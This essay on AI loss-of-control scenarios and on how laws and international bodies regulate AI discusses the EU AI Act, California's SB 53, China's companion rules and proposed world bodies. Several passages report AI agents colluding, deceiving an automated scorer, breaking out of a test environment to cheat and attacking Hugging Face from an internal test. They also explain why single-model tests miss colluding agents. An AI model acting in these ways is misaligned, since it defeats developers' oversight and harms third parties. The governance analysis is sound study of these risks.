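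There are better reasons not to extrapolate far. All the agents belonged to one company, which had trained them to collaborate, and none had a user who would lose if another agent succeeded. So the attack showed that the agents had compatible aims and a way to communicate, but it was a poor test of whether the landlord's agent would side with the tenant's. Cotra also says the agents made sacrifices only when the others stood to gain a lot.

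The agents also barely thought about humans. Cotra finds this the most comforting part, though she doesn't expect it to last. She thinks that if the agents had read that people, not an automated scorer, would check their work, they would probably have put the same effort into fooling people. The behaviour doesn't seem limited to hacking exercises. According to Cotra, OpenAI also described a biology task with a missing tool, where the model broke out of its test environment and cheated.

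### No AI actor at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. The paper does not rely on premises 2 to 4, and starts instead from the reasons institutions serve people at all.

Institutions respond to people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because institutions need them. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, whose spending keeps firms in business. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse an order. If AI does most of this work, institutions would lose much less by ignoring people.

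Competition then pushes institutions in the same direction without anyone planning it. A firm that has people review every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers in charge may fear a faster neighbour. This can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The result resembles the correlated failures of identical coding assistants, except that the common cause is a shared incentive rather than a shared flaw.

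One remedy is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their work or taxes. They point to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments are often less accountable to their citizens. This isn't inevitable, since Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, but Norway also kept taxing wages.

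They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what governments do. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The argument for relative disempowerment is much stronger, because absolute disempowerment would require voters to fail to protect themselves throughout a long period in which they still had votes and property.

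*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenarios do depend on this, because people keep their bargaining power as long as employers and governments need them for something important. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk without a single defining event. Without such an event, it would be hard to tell when to object.

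General ability might also appear without a single general system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this *patchwork AGI* (artificial general intelligence). In their example, one agent splits the work on a financial report among others. One finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse them. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. With enough agents and enough kinds of work, the network might be able to do nearly everything, and nobody would have built or tested it as a whole.

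Part of their case is already out of date. They wrote that most models could handle software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. METR has since estimated that Claude Mythos Preview can handle tasks of at least 16 hours. A single model may therefore develop general ability before a network does. Their economic argument has held up better, since customers have little reason to pay for the best model when a cheap specialised agent will do.

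The patchwork AGI hypothesis is a claim about ability, so it supports premise 1 but leaves open whether anyone loses control. Tomašev and colleagues think some networks could become group agents with aims of their own, much as corporations do. In that case, premise 4 could be true of the group without being true of any member. Other networks would work more like a market, with no overall aim.

They also think a network could be easier to govern than one powerful system, because people can inspect and slow down the messages between agents but can't easily read a model's reasoning from its weights. But the July message board had too many messages for investigators to search without an AI model's help, even though the messages were readable. Tomašev and colleagues concede that agents could overwhelm human reviewers.

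### People and institutions as the actors

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the view behind all of these forecasts that AI is something like a separate species. They offer "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, explains that they group AI with electricity, the car and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

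*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic system, a regulator can demand evidence, and an insurer can raise its premiums. People would therefore have many chances to prevent a loss of control.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that people and institutions make the important decisions, at least at first. They disagree about whether the hospital can keep refusing once its competitors have bought the system and its specialists have retired. The answer depends on how fast organisations change and how strong competition is, so more evidence about AI systems' goals wouldn't settle it.

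The July attack is evidence against part of the normal-technology view. It happened during an internal test, mostly with an unreleased model, so the harm came before any customer or regulator could refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving agents a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that people did stop the agents. Both points are fair, but the first makes "deployment" broad enough to cover much of what happens inside an AI company, where outsiders have little influence.

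### Early signs and failed safeguards

Each version predicts something that people could look for before control was lost.

| Version | Early sign | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One system far ahead | A company's internal models pull away from its rivals', and progress speeds up | Rivals keep matching each advance within months |
| Many systems make common cause | Agents with different users protect each other at the users' expense | Agents report each other when silence would pay |
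| Gradual disempowerment | Workers' share of income falls, and AI systems spend more money without supervision | Organisations take decisions back from AI, even at some cost |
| Patchwork AGI | Networks routinely do many kinds of work that no member can do alone | The best single model can do almost everything the networks can |
| Normal technology | Organisations adopt AI slowly and correct faults as they appear | Serious harm spreads before anyone outside the developer can act |

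A safeguard designed for one version of the forecast can be useless in another. A company that worries about a single powerful system will test each new model by itself. Such tests would miss agents that behave well alone but collude in a group, and would pass every member of a patchwork AGI if each fell below the danger threshold.

Spreading advanced models among many competing companies is a sensible precaution against a single AI system taking control. It fails if the competitors' models collude, because people were relying on those models to check each other. Blocking communication between the models would help against collusion, but it would not stop a single system that is far ahead of the others, or keep many firms from each handing decisions over to AI for their own reasons.

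An off switch protects people against a system they want to stop and can do without. After gradual disempowerment, the switch might still work, but a tax office with no human staff left couldn't use it without ending tax collection. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking workers' share of income and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Tracking these might reveal a slow handover years in advance, but it might not give any warning of a rogue deployment inside an AI company.

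The versions can also happen together. In Cotra's scenario, agents cooperate in secret and gain strength from the leading company's progress, while employees willingly hand so much work to AI that nobody notices a few thousand extra agents. Security checks that could find those agents would be worth having even if the normal-technology view is right, because they would also catch human intruders.

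Some precautions against one version of lost control could make another more likely. Hanson lists the fixed costs of complying with regulation among the things that encourage large technology firms. A licensing rule that only two or three companies could afford to follow might make their agents easier to supervise, but it would also remove many of the rivals that could keep one system from getting far ahead.

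## What a law on AI can regulate

A licensing rule has to specify who or what needs a licence. In 2016, a panel of AI researchers from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running project at Stanford University, doubted that anyone could do this for AI as a whole. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the panel agreed attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided". The panel reasoned that AI has no clear definition because "it isn't any one thing", and that its risks differ greatly from one field to another.

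Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, expected that governments would need "new or retooled laws". They started from the American arrangement, in which each agency deals with AI in its own field. *AI Policy, Now and in the Future*, a chapter of the same AI100 report, gives the examples of the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration for drones, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for high-speed trading. AI100 returned to the subject in 2021 and found "few easy answers" about which policies to adopt or who should regulate.

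Lawmakers have chosen at least five things to regulate. A rule can apply to a *technique*, meaning the way the software works, or to a *use*, such as deciding who gets a loan. It can also apply to a *model*, to the *developer* that trains it, or to a *service* that a provider offers to the public. One statute can combine several of these, as the European Union's AI Act does.

Four cases help to compare them:

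- a formula that a bank uses to score people who apply for loans
- a protein-folding model that a university laboratory uses for research
- a frontier general-purpose model, meaning one of the most capable on the market
- an agent that a twelve-person start-up sells to small businesses for office work, which uses one company's model to plan, another's to read documents and a third's to write code

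### Techniques

Early European attempts to define AI support the panel's first objection. An EU white paper described AI as a "collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power". According to AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning*, members of the Dutch group ALLAI replied that this definition would cover "any piece of software ever written".

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines AI more narrowly. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions (current text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It may adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to.

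Whether software counts as AI under the Act depends mostly on the word "infers", which can separate two programs that behave identically. Suppose the bank's managers write a formula that adds 40 points for a steady job and subtracts 60 for a missed payment. A rival bank trains a program on its past loans, and the program arrives at the same numbers, so an applicant would get the same score from either bank. A recital to the Act excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so the managers' formula falls outside the definition. The rival's program probably falls inside it, although the European Commission's guidelines also exclude some simple statistical methods.

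This defect is not serious, because the definition by itself triggers very little. The main duty that applies to AI systems whatever their use is to help staff understand the systems they work with, which the Act calls "AI literacy". This duty became weaker in 2026. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but now they have to take measures that support its development, without guaranteeing that any employee reaches a particular level. Most of the Act's other duties depend on something more specific than being AI, so the Act follows the panel's advice more closely than its title suggests.

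European Union lawmakers did sort AI by technique for one administrative purpose, which was to determine which outside bodies are qualified to check AI systems. Some systems need such a check before they go on sale, and checking image software takes different skills from checking a chatbot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore added a list of codes for these bodies. The list has one code for systems based on hand-written knowledge or search, five for machine learning on different kinds of data, one for generative AI, and one for "other emerging AI technologies", which covers everything else, including agentic AI. Codes used for this purpose don't need to be as exact as a criminal law.

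### Uses

A rule on a use applies to what somebody does with the software. Under the AI Act, for example, an employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use the same software on its customers, but the software then counts as high-risk, so its provider and the shop have to meet requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

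Assessing whether a person is creditworthy is also on the high-risk list, although detecting financial fraud isn't. The bank's formula therefore has to meet the requirements if it counts as AI. The start-up's agent would have to meet them if sold for deciding loan applications, but not if sold for chasing unpaid invoices.

None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date for listed uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys, to 2 August 2028. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards and national inspection arrangements weren't ready. There is also a large exception for older systems. If the bank's supplier puts its formula on the market before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the high-risk rules won't apply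 to it unless the formula is intended for a public authority.

A rule about uses doesn't have to mention AI. The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants the reasons for refusing them credit, whether a manager, a hand-written formula or a neural network made the decision. The Act covers both banks in the example, while the European definition may cover only one. Applying regardless of technique is probably the best feature of rules about uses, because an applicant who is refused credit has no reason to care which technique the lender used.

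The UK has mostly taken this route, leaving AI to the regulators that already supervise finance, medicine and data protection. But on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* had listed no bill on frontier AI. A single regulator could still treat AI systems differently, applying some duties to credit scoring and others to chatbots, much as one health and safety agency inspects both farms and factories. It would, however, need to learn what the financial regulator already knows about lending.

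The protein-folding model is a harder case for rules about uses. The AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exemption makes sense for a laboratory studying a liver enzyme, where the AI itself harms nobody and other laws cover any resulting drug. But if someone used such a model to help design a toxin, the exemption would leave the problem to criminal law and the rules on dangerous materials, which mostly apply later.

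A rule about one use of AI can also apply to providers of general-purpose software who never intended that use. From 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act will ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps sold for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

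### Models

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers that break them since August 2026.

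Providers have heavier duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the products that use them. Correlated failures like those of the thousand coding assistants would fit this definition. Providers of these models must also test for and reduce such risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

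Since nobody can measure systemic risk directly, the Act uses the amount of computing in training as a first guess. It presumes that a model has the relevant abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights would cross the line after about 8.3 trillion word fragments, because 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8.3 × 10¹²) is roughly 10²⁵.

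A threshold based on the amount of computing used to train a model is useful because a company can calculate that amount before training is finished. But the amount is only a rough guide to the model's ability. Better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing, and the threshold doesn't count the computing that an agent later uses to think through a task.

The Act partly allows for this. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that a provider whose model is over the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Smaller and more efficient versions of a large general-purpose model still count as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel,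 under the article reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The frontier model clearly falls under these rules. The protein-folding model doesn't, however much computing it took, because it does one kind of task. The start-up's agent shows a gap in the rules. Suppose each of its three models took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The total, 1.8 × 10²⁵, is above the threshold, but the Act counts each model separately, and each is below it. The agent might be able to do things that none of its models can do alone, but the Commission would have no reason to examine it based on the computing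 threshold.

### Developers

Several American states have aimed their laws at the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly adaptable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a *large frontier developer* as a company that has trained one and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's compute threshold is ten times the European one, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but would not be a frontier model in California.

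SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Smaller companies that train frontier models have fewer duties, but they too must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

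New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also targets large developers.

Laws like these are possible partly because there are few such companies. A state can easily find them, and they can afford to comply. They also control things that no rule about a finished product would cover, such as whether a thief could copy the weights or whether anyone monitors the agents that run overnight.

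SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety plan and then penalises it for not following the plan. There is some evidence for this approach, though it could simply reward vague plans. AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* describes research on privacy law in the United States and four European countries. Detailed rules in Spain and France encouraged companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. Companies in the United States and Germany, where the goals were more ambiguous but the demands for transparency were tough and enforcement was meaningful, took more responsibility for privacy themselves. The research covers five countries and a different subject, so it can't show that the same thing will happen with AI. It also suggests that self-written plans work only if someone enforces them, and SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company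 the law counts as large.

These state laws apply to neither the bank nor the start-up, because neither has trained a frontier model. They would apply to the makers of the start-up's three models only if those companies had trained one. Such a law still partly regulates the model itself. For example, Google can be a large frontier developer because of its general-purpose models, but that doesn't make AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, a frontier model.

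### Services

China's rules on human-like AI interaction apply to services such as chatbot companions, whatever model they run on. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that simulated a human personality and way of communicating and interacted emotionally with the public. It required providers to remind users that they were talking to AI and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Services with at least a million registered users, or 100,000 active in a month, needed a security assessment.

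China's rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reports that two of the country's largest technology companies were changing their products before that date.

A service rule suits the problem of dependence on AI companions, because dependence takes weeks of conversation to develop and an inspector could learn little about it from a single answer or from the model's weights. The number of users is also a better threshold than computing power, because a small model could keep a million lonely people talking. But the draft's definition would have excluded most of what AI does. The bank's formula and the protein-folding model would not be covered, because they have no personality. The frontier model would be covered when a company sells it as a companion, but not when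 it is used to review code. The start-up's agent would be covered only if its makers gave it a personality that customers were meant to bond with.

### The four cases together

The table uses the European rules for techniques, uses and models, California's SB 53 for developers, and China's draft definition for services.

| Object of the rule | Credit-scoring formula | Protein-folding model in a laboratory | Frontier general-purpose model | Agent built from three firms' models |
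|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Only if it learned from data | Fits the definition, but exempt as research | Covered once it is part of a system | Covered |
| Use | High-risk from December 2027 if it counts as AI | Exempt as research | Depends on the product | Depends on the task it is sold for |
| Model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, with extra duties for systemic risk | Each model separately |
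| Developer | Not covered | Not covered | Covered above 10²⁶ operations | Only the models' makers, if large enough |
| Service | Not covered | Not covered | Only as a companion | Only with a human-like personality |

The agent is the most awkward case, because several rules apply to its parts and only two apply to the whole. The European Act does make the start-up responsible for the system, even though other companies supplied the models. Under the Act, the start-up is a *downstream provider*, a company that builds a system around a model.

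The start-up's twelve people may be unable to meet the requirements without the suppliers' help. If the agent decides on loans, they need to know how the planning model behaves when an applicant's documents contradict each other, and perhaps only its developer has tested this. The Act requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide, and the Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. The duty covers only high-risk systems, so it wouldn't help the start-up if its agent were used only to chase invoices and began threatening customers.

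AI100 noticed a version of this problem in 2016. Modern software often combines parts from several vendors, many of whom don't know what the finished product will do. The models in the start-up's agent are parts of this kind. The panel thought it neither feasible nor desirable to hold every vendor to the standard for the most dangerous application, but it also thought it unwise to allow unregulated parts in such applications, and it left this trade-off unresolved.

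### Sector rules or model rules

The best argument for regulating uses sector by sector is that the same error can do much more harm in one use than in another. A model that misreads 2% of documents is a nuisance when it files receipts but a serious danger when it reads prescriptions. A medical regulator knows how much harm a wrong dose does and can ask for evidence from real patients. A regulator that examines only the model has to guess how people will use it, and might impose the standard for prescriptions on everyone who files receipts. Kerry and Mishra want governments to regulate by sector for this reason, and Mueller's reason for regulating applications is similar.

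Sector rules also last longer than compute thresholds. The American law on credit refusals has applied since the 1970s, though lenders have changed their techniques several times. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations could be outdated within a few years, either because hundreds of ordinary models exceed it or because dangerous ones can be trained with less.

The argument for regulating models or developers starts with flaws that many products share. Suppose a thousand products in thirty sectors use a model with a flaw, and each sector's regulator checks every product in its sector, with a 90% chance of finding the flaw each time. On average, a hundred products will still go on sale with the flaw. Most of the companies selling the other nine hundred couldn't repair the model because they don't have its weights, but the developer could repair it once for every product.

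The other part of the argument is that some harm happens before there is any use to regulate. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, and it is hard to say which sector regulator should have prevented it.

That attack also shows that a law can regulate models or developers and still fail to cover such an incident. The European definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. That exclusion may well cover the unreleased research model that most of the attacking agents ran on. The Act also exempts testing before a product goes on sale. This exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant this test to be isolated. The Commission may still hear about some unreleased models, because a provider must notify it within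 two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold.

California's law comes closer, since it requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally. But its definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on death or injury, and the July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. One part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack qualifies. A rule requiring developers to report when an agent breaks into somebody else's computers would have been much easier to apply.

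The weight given to rules about models and rules about uses should therefore depend on where the harm starts. With the credit-scoring formula, the harm starts with the lender's decision, so a rule about models would add nothing. A rule about uses comes too late for an agent that escapes from a test, because that harm starts at the developer. Both kinds of rule are needed for the start-up's agent, since its faults may come from the models or from how the start-up connected them.

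The AI100 panel's second reason has held up well. Duties such as accuracy and explanation have to vary by field, and lawmakers have mostly let them. The panel's first reason is a weaker objection to a law on frontier models, because "a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations" is a definite category even if "AI" is not. Whether that is the right category to regulate is a harder question. Software companies have also had their own reasons to prefer rules about uses. AI100 notes that Google, Facebook and Amazon lobbied to stay out of the American category of critical infrastructure, which the government defined by the end user's application rather than by who made the software.

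### AI systems as a fourth kind of actor

All of these laws treat AI as something that people make, sell or use. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that this leaves out some of the power that AI systems now have. It proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises.

They object that regulators keep borrowing categories from older technologies. Regulators who treat AI as a product concentrate on safety at the point of sale, while those who treat it as a platform give each user rights to information and redress. Neither approach deals well with a system that gradually changes what a whole population reads, because no single product has failed and no single user has a strong complaint. They also criticise the AI Act for sorting AI by application rather than capability. That criticism is fair for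 the Act's list of high-risk uses but not for its rules on general-purpose models.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose that a system has become an actor when others have to organise their behaviour around it, have to treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. Passing this test doesn't make the system a person or imply that it is conscious. They argue that courts and governments came to treat companies as actors in much the same way, because other people already had to deal with companies as actors. A market fails the test because it has no clear boundary and makes no decisions of its own.

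Of the four cases, the bank's formula could pass if every lender in a region used it, because applicants couldn't get around it and would have to arrange their finances to suit it. The protein-folding model would probably fail, because a laboratory can check a doubtful shape by experiment. The frontier model might pass in an organisation that had rebuilt its work around it and fail in one that was trying it out. The start-up's agent fails as long as its customers can cancel their subscriptions, even though, unlike the formula, it plans, uses tools and works around obstacles.

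The test measures how much others depend on a system, not whether the system is an agent, as one of the paper's own examples illustrates. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign school-leavers' grades after the pandemic had cancelled their exams. The algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and the government abandoned it after a public outcry. For a few days, hundreds of thousands of people had to treat its outputs as decisions, but nobody needed to ask what goals it had.

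The proposal also does not require AI to be a single actor. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that there are many distinct AI actors, just as there are many states and firms. Their tables nonetheless give "AI" a single column beside the State and Enterprises, with powers such as moving faster than regulation. The table of how each kind of actor can check the others has no entry for one AI system checking another. It also leaves out rivalry between firms and between states, but the omission matters more for AI because Drexler and others hope to use AI systems to check one another.

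Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mostly suggest duties and powers for people. Communities could refuse an AI system after an assessment of its effects. Permission for a system to make decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it, and officials could override the system where the stakes are high. Companies that deploy AI would owe a duty of care to the people affected, and independent bodies could demand evidence from those companies. AI might be barred from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. A legislature could adopt all of these remedies without calling any AI system an actor. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues don't try to settle who is accountable when an AI system does harm, so a court dealing with an AI agent would still have to look to liability law.

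Their idea is more useful for deciding where to look for problems. They describe a British welfare fraud detection system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result, because the staff they complained to were relying on the same output. A rule that checked only the software's error rate before deployment could have missed this, since part of the problem was that nobody in the office could overrule the software. They point out that the algorithm couldn't explain its decisions or apologise. The department could do both, and a law could require it to keep enough trained staff to reopen cases.

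## One international institution or several

A British law can make a government department keep enough staff to reopen cases, but it can't force a foreign company to monitor its AI agents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Incidents like this have led to calls for a world body. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported one such call in mid-September. Days later, leaders of more than 20 countries asked for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

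People who want a world body for AI often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, the IPCC assesses evidence and CERN does research, so these models would suit different problems.

### An inspectorate, a panel and a laboratory

The IAEA checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Governments declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. This is possible because the material is scarce, hard to make and measurable. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the rough amount needed for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy has to be to matter.

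Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Inspectors could find a data centre of that size and count its chips.

The comparison fails once training ends, because the trained model is a file and, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief could run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, perhaps too few for an inspector to notice.

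The location of a chip also doesn't show who is using it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations can rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chip controls also have a different purpose from nuclear inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and are promised access to civilian nuclear technology. American chip controls are meant partly to preserve a lead over China, so China has little reason to welcome inspectors.

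Even nuclear inspection depends on governments letting inspectors in. Business Standard's *Nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, says IAEA chief* (2026) reports that the agency's inspectors were still waiting to return to Iran in October and had no oversight of North Korea's programme. Questions about Syria's nuclear activities remained open for nearly two decades. An AI inspectorate could expect similar refusals and would have less time to overcome them.

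The IPCC's scientists assess published climate research, but the IPCC has no inspectors and makes no rules. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes it harder for them to dispute the basic evidence later. Governments also disagree about the evidence on AI, and the UN has set up a somewhat similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and don't answer to any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

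The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists its seven domains, which range from agriculture and child safety to security and the environment. A panel can have such a broad remit because it only has to describe the evidence, whereas an inspectorate would need a separate set of rules for each domain.

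The climate comparison fails on speed and access to evidence. The IPCC takes years to complete each full assessment and works mostly from published research, but much of the best evidence about AI is in companies' internal records, such as those of the July attack on Hugging Face. The UN panel acknowledges the timing problem and, as Xinhua reports, warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act.

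CERN mainly lets its member states share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Its scientists publish what they find, and it has no authority over anyone else's accelerators. This model suits AI research because computing power is expensive. The Standard reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. A joint laboratory could give researchers in those countries somewhere to study large models.

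But companies and armies would both want a new frontier model, whereas a new particle has no immediate buyer. If the laboratory published the weights, anyone could use them. If it kept them secret, its members would have to agree on who got access. And if its models became far more capable than any company's, it would become the single dominant project that leads to loss of control in some forecasts. A laboratory that only tested models and studied safety would avoid most of these problems, though it would still need companies to share their models.

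### The case for and against centralisation

A world body, whatever its model, would bring several AI issues under one authority. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to assess the possible benefits and drawbacks. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree, with trade highly centralised and environmental policy much less so.

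One possible advantage of a single institution is political weight. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is powerful enough that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Without such a central authority, agreements can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting substances with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol worsened climate change, which another treaty was meant to address, and governments took decades to correct the problem.

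A single body is also easier to take part in. In 2026 the G7, the UN and the International Telecommunication Union all held major meetings on AI within roughly six weeks, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A large country can send experts to all of them, but a small one may have to choose. A single body also makes it simpler to share warnings about dangerous incidents. Twenty countries would need 190 separate channels to warn each other directly, but only 20 connections to a shared registry.

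Centralisation may also reduce *forum shopping*, in which a government or company takes an issue to whichever body suits it best. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from a UN trade conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. But forum shopping can also help. When talks on landmines went slowly, frustrated campaigners moved to a new forum and got a treaty banning the mines.

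The first drawback is slowness. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* cites the UN panel's finding that the complexity of tasks AI models can complete has been doubling every few months. Even if it doubled only every six months, it would double about 15 times during talks as long as the Uruguay Round.

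A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists have only one institution to win over, and its procedures may be hard to change once its members have agreed on them. Cihon and colleagues add that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its institutions fail at once. But if the institutions depend on the same few companies for information, they could all miss the same danger, as a group of similar models can.

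Finally, there is a trade-off between wide membership and strict duties. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate. The weaker terms applied to every other country too, and the United States later withdrew anyway.

These examples show that each effect can happen but don't establish how often. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the WTO may be powerful largely because the United States backed it. If so, an AI body with a similar structure would need similar backing to be as powerful. They conclude that a well-designed body with a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

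### What exists in late 2026

Cihon and colleagues expected international AI governance to remain fragmented, and it has. It is a *regime complex*, a set of institutions that deal with the same issue and overlap in membership, with none in charge of the rest. Their definition requires at least three institutions whose rules or activities can interfere with each other.

The UN panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance have the widest reach. The dialogue brought together all 193 UN member states in Geneva in July 2026 and used the panel's report as evidence. Neither body can order a government or company to do anything. The panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines worldwide. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel considers them fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested to see whether they work.

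The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024. Countries that join must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention excludes national defence and gives each country some choice over how to deal with private companies. The trade-off between broad membership and strict duties evidently applies to small groups of countries as well.

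National institutes such as the UK's AISI do more technical work. Ten countries and the European Union agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to connect theirs, according to Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*. Such a network lets governments compare testing methods without negotiating a treaty, but it can't make a company submit a model for testing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, works on shared principles and incident reporting.

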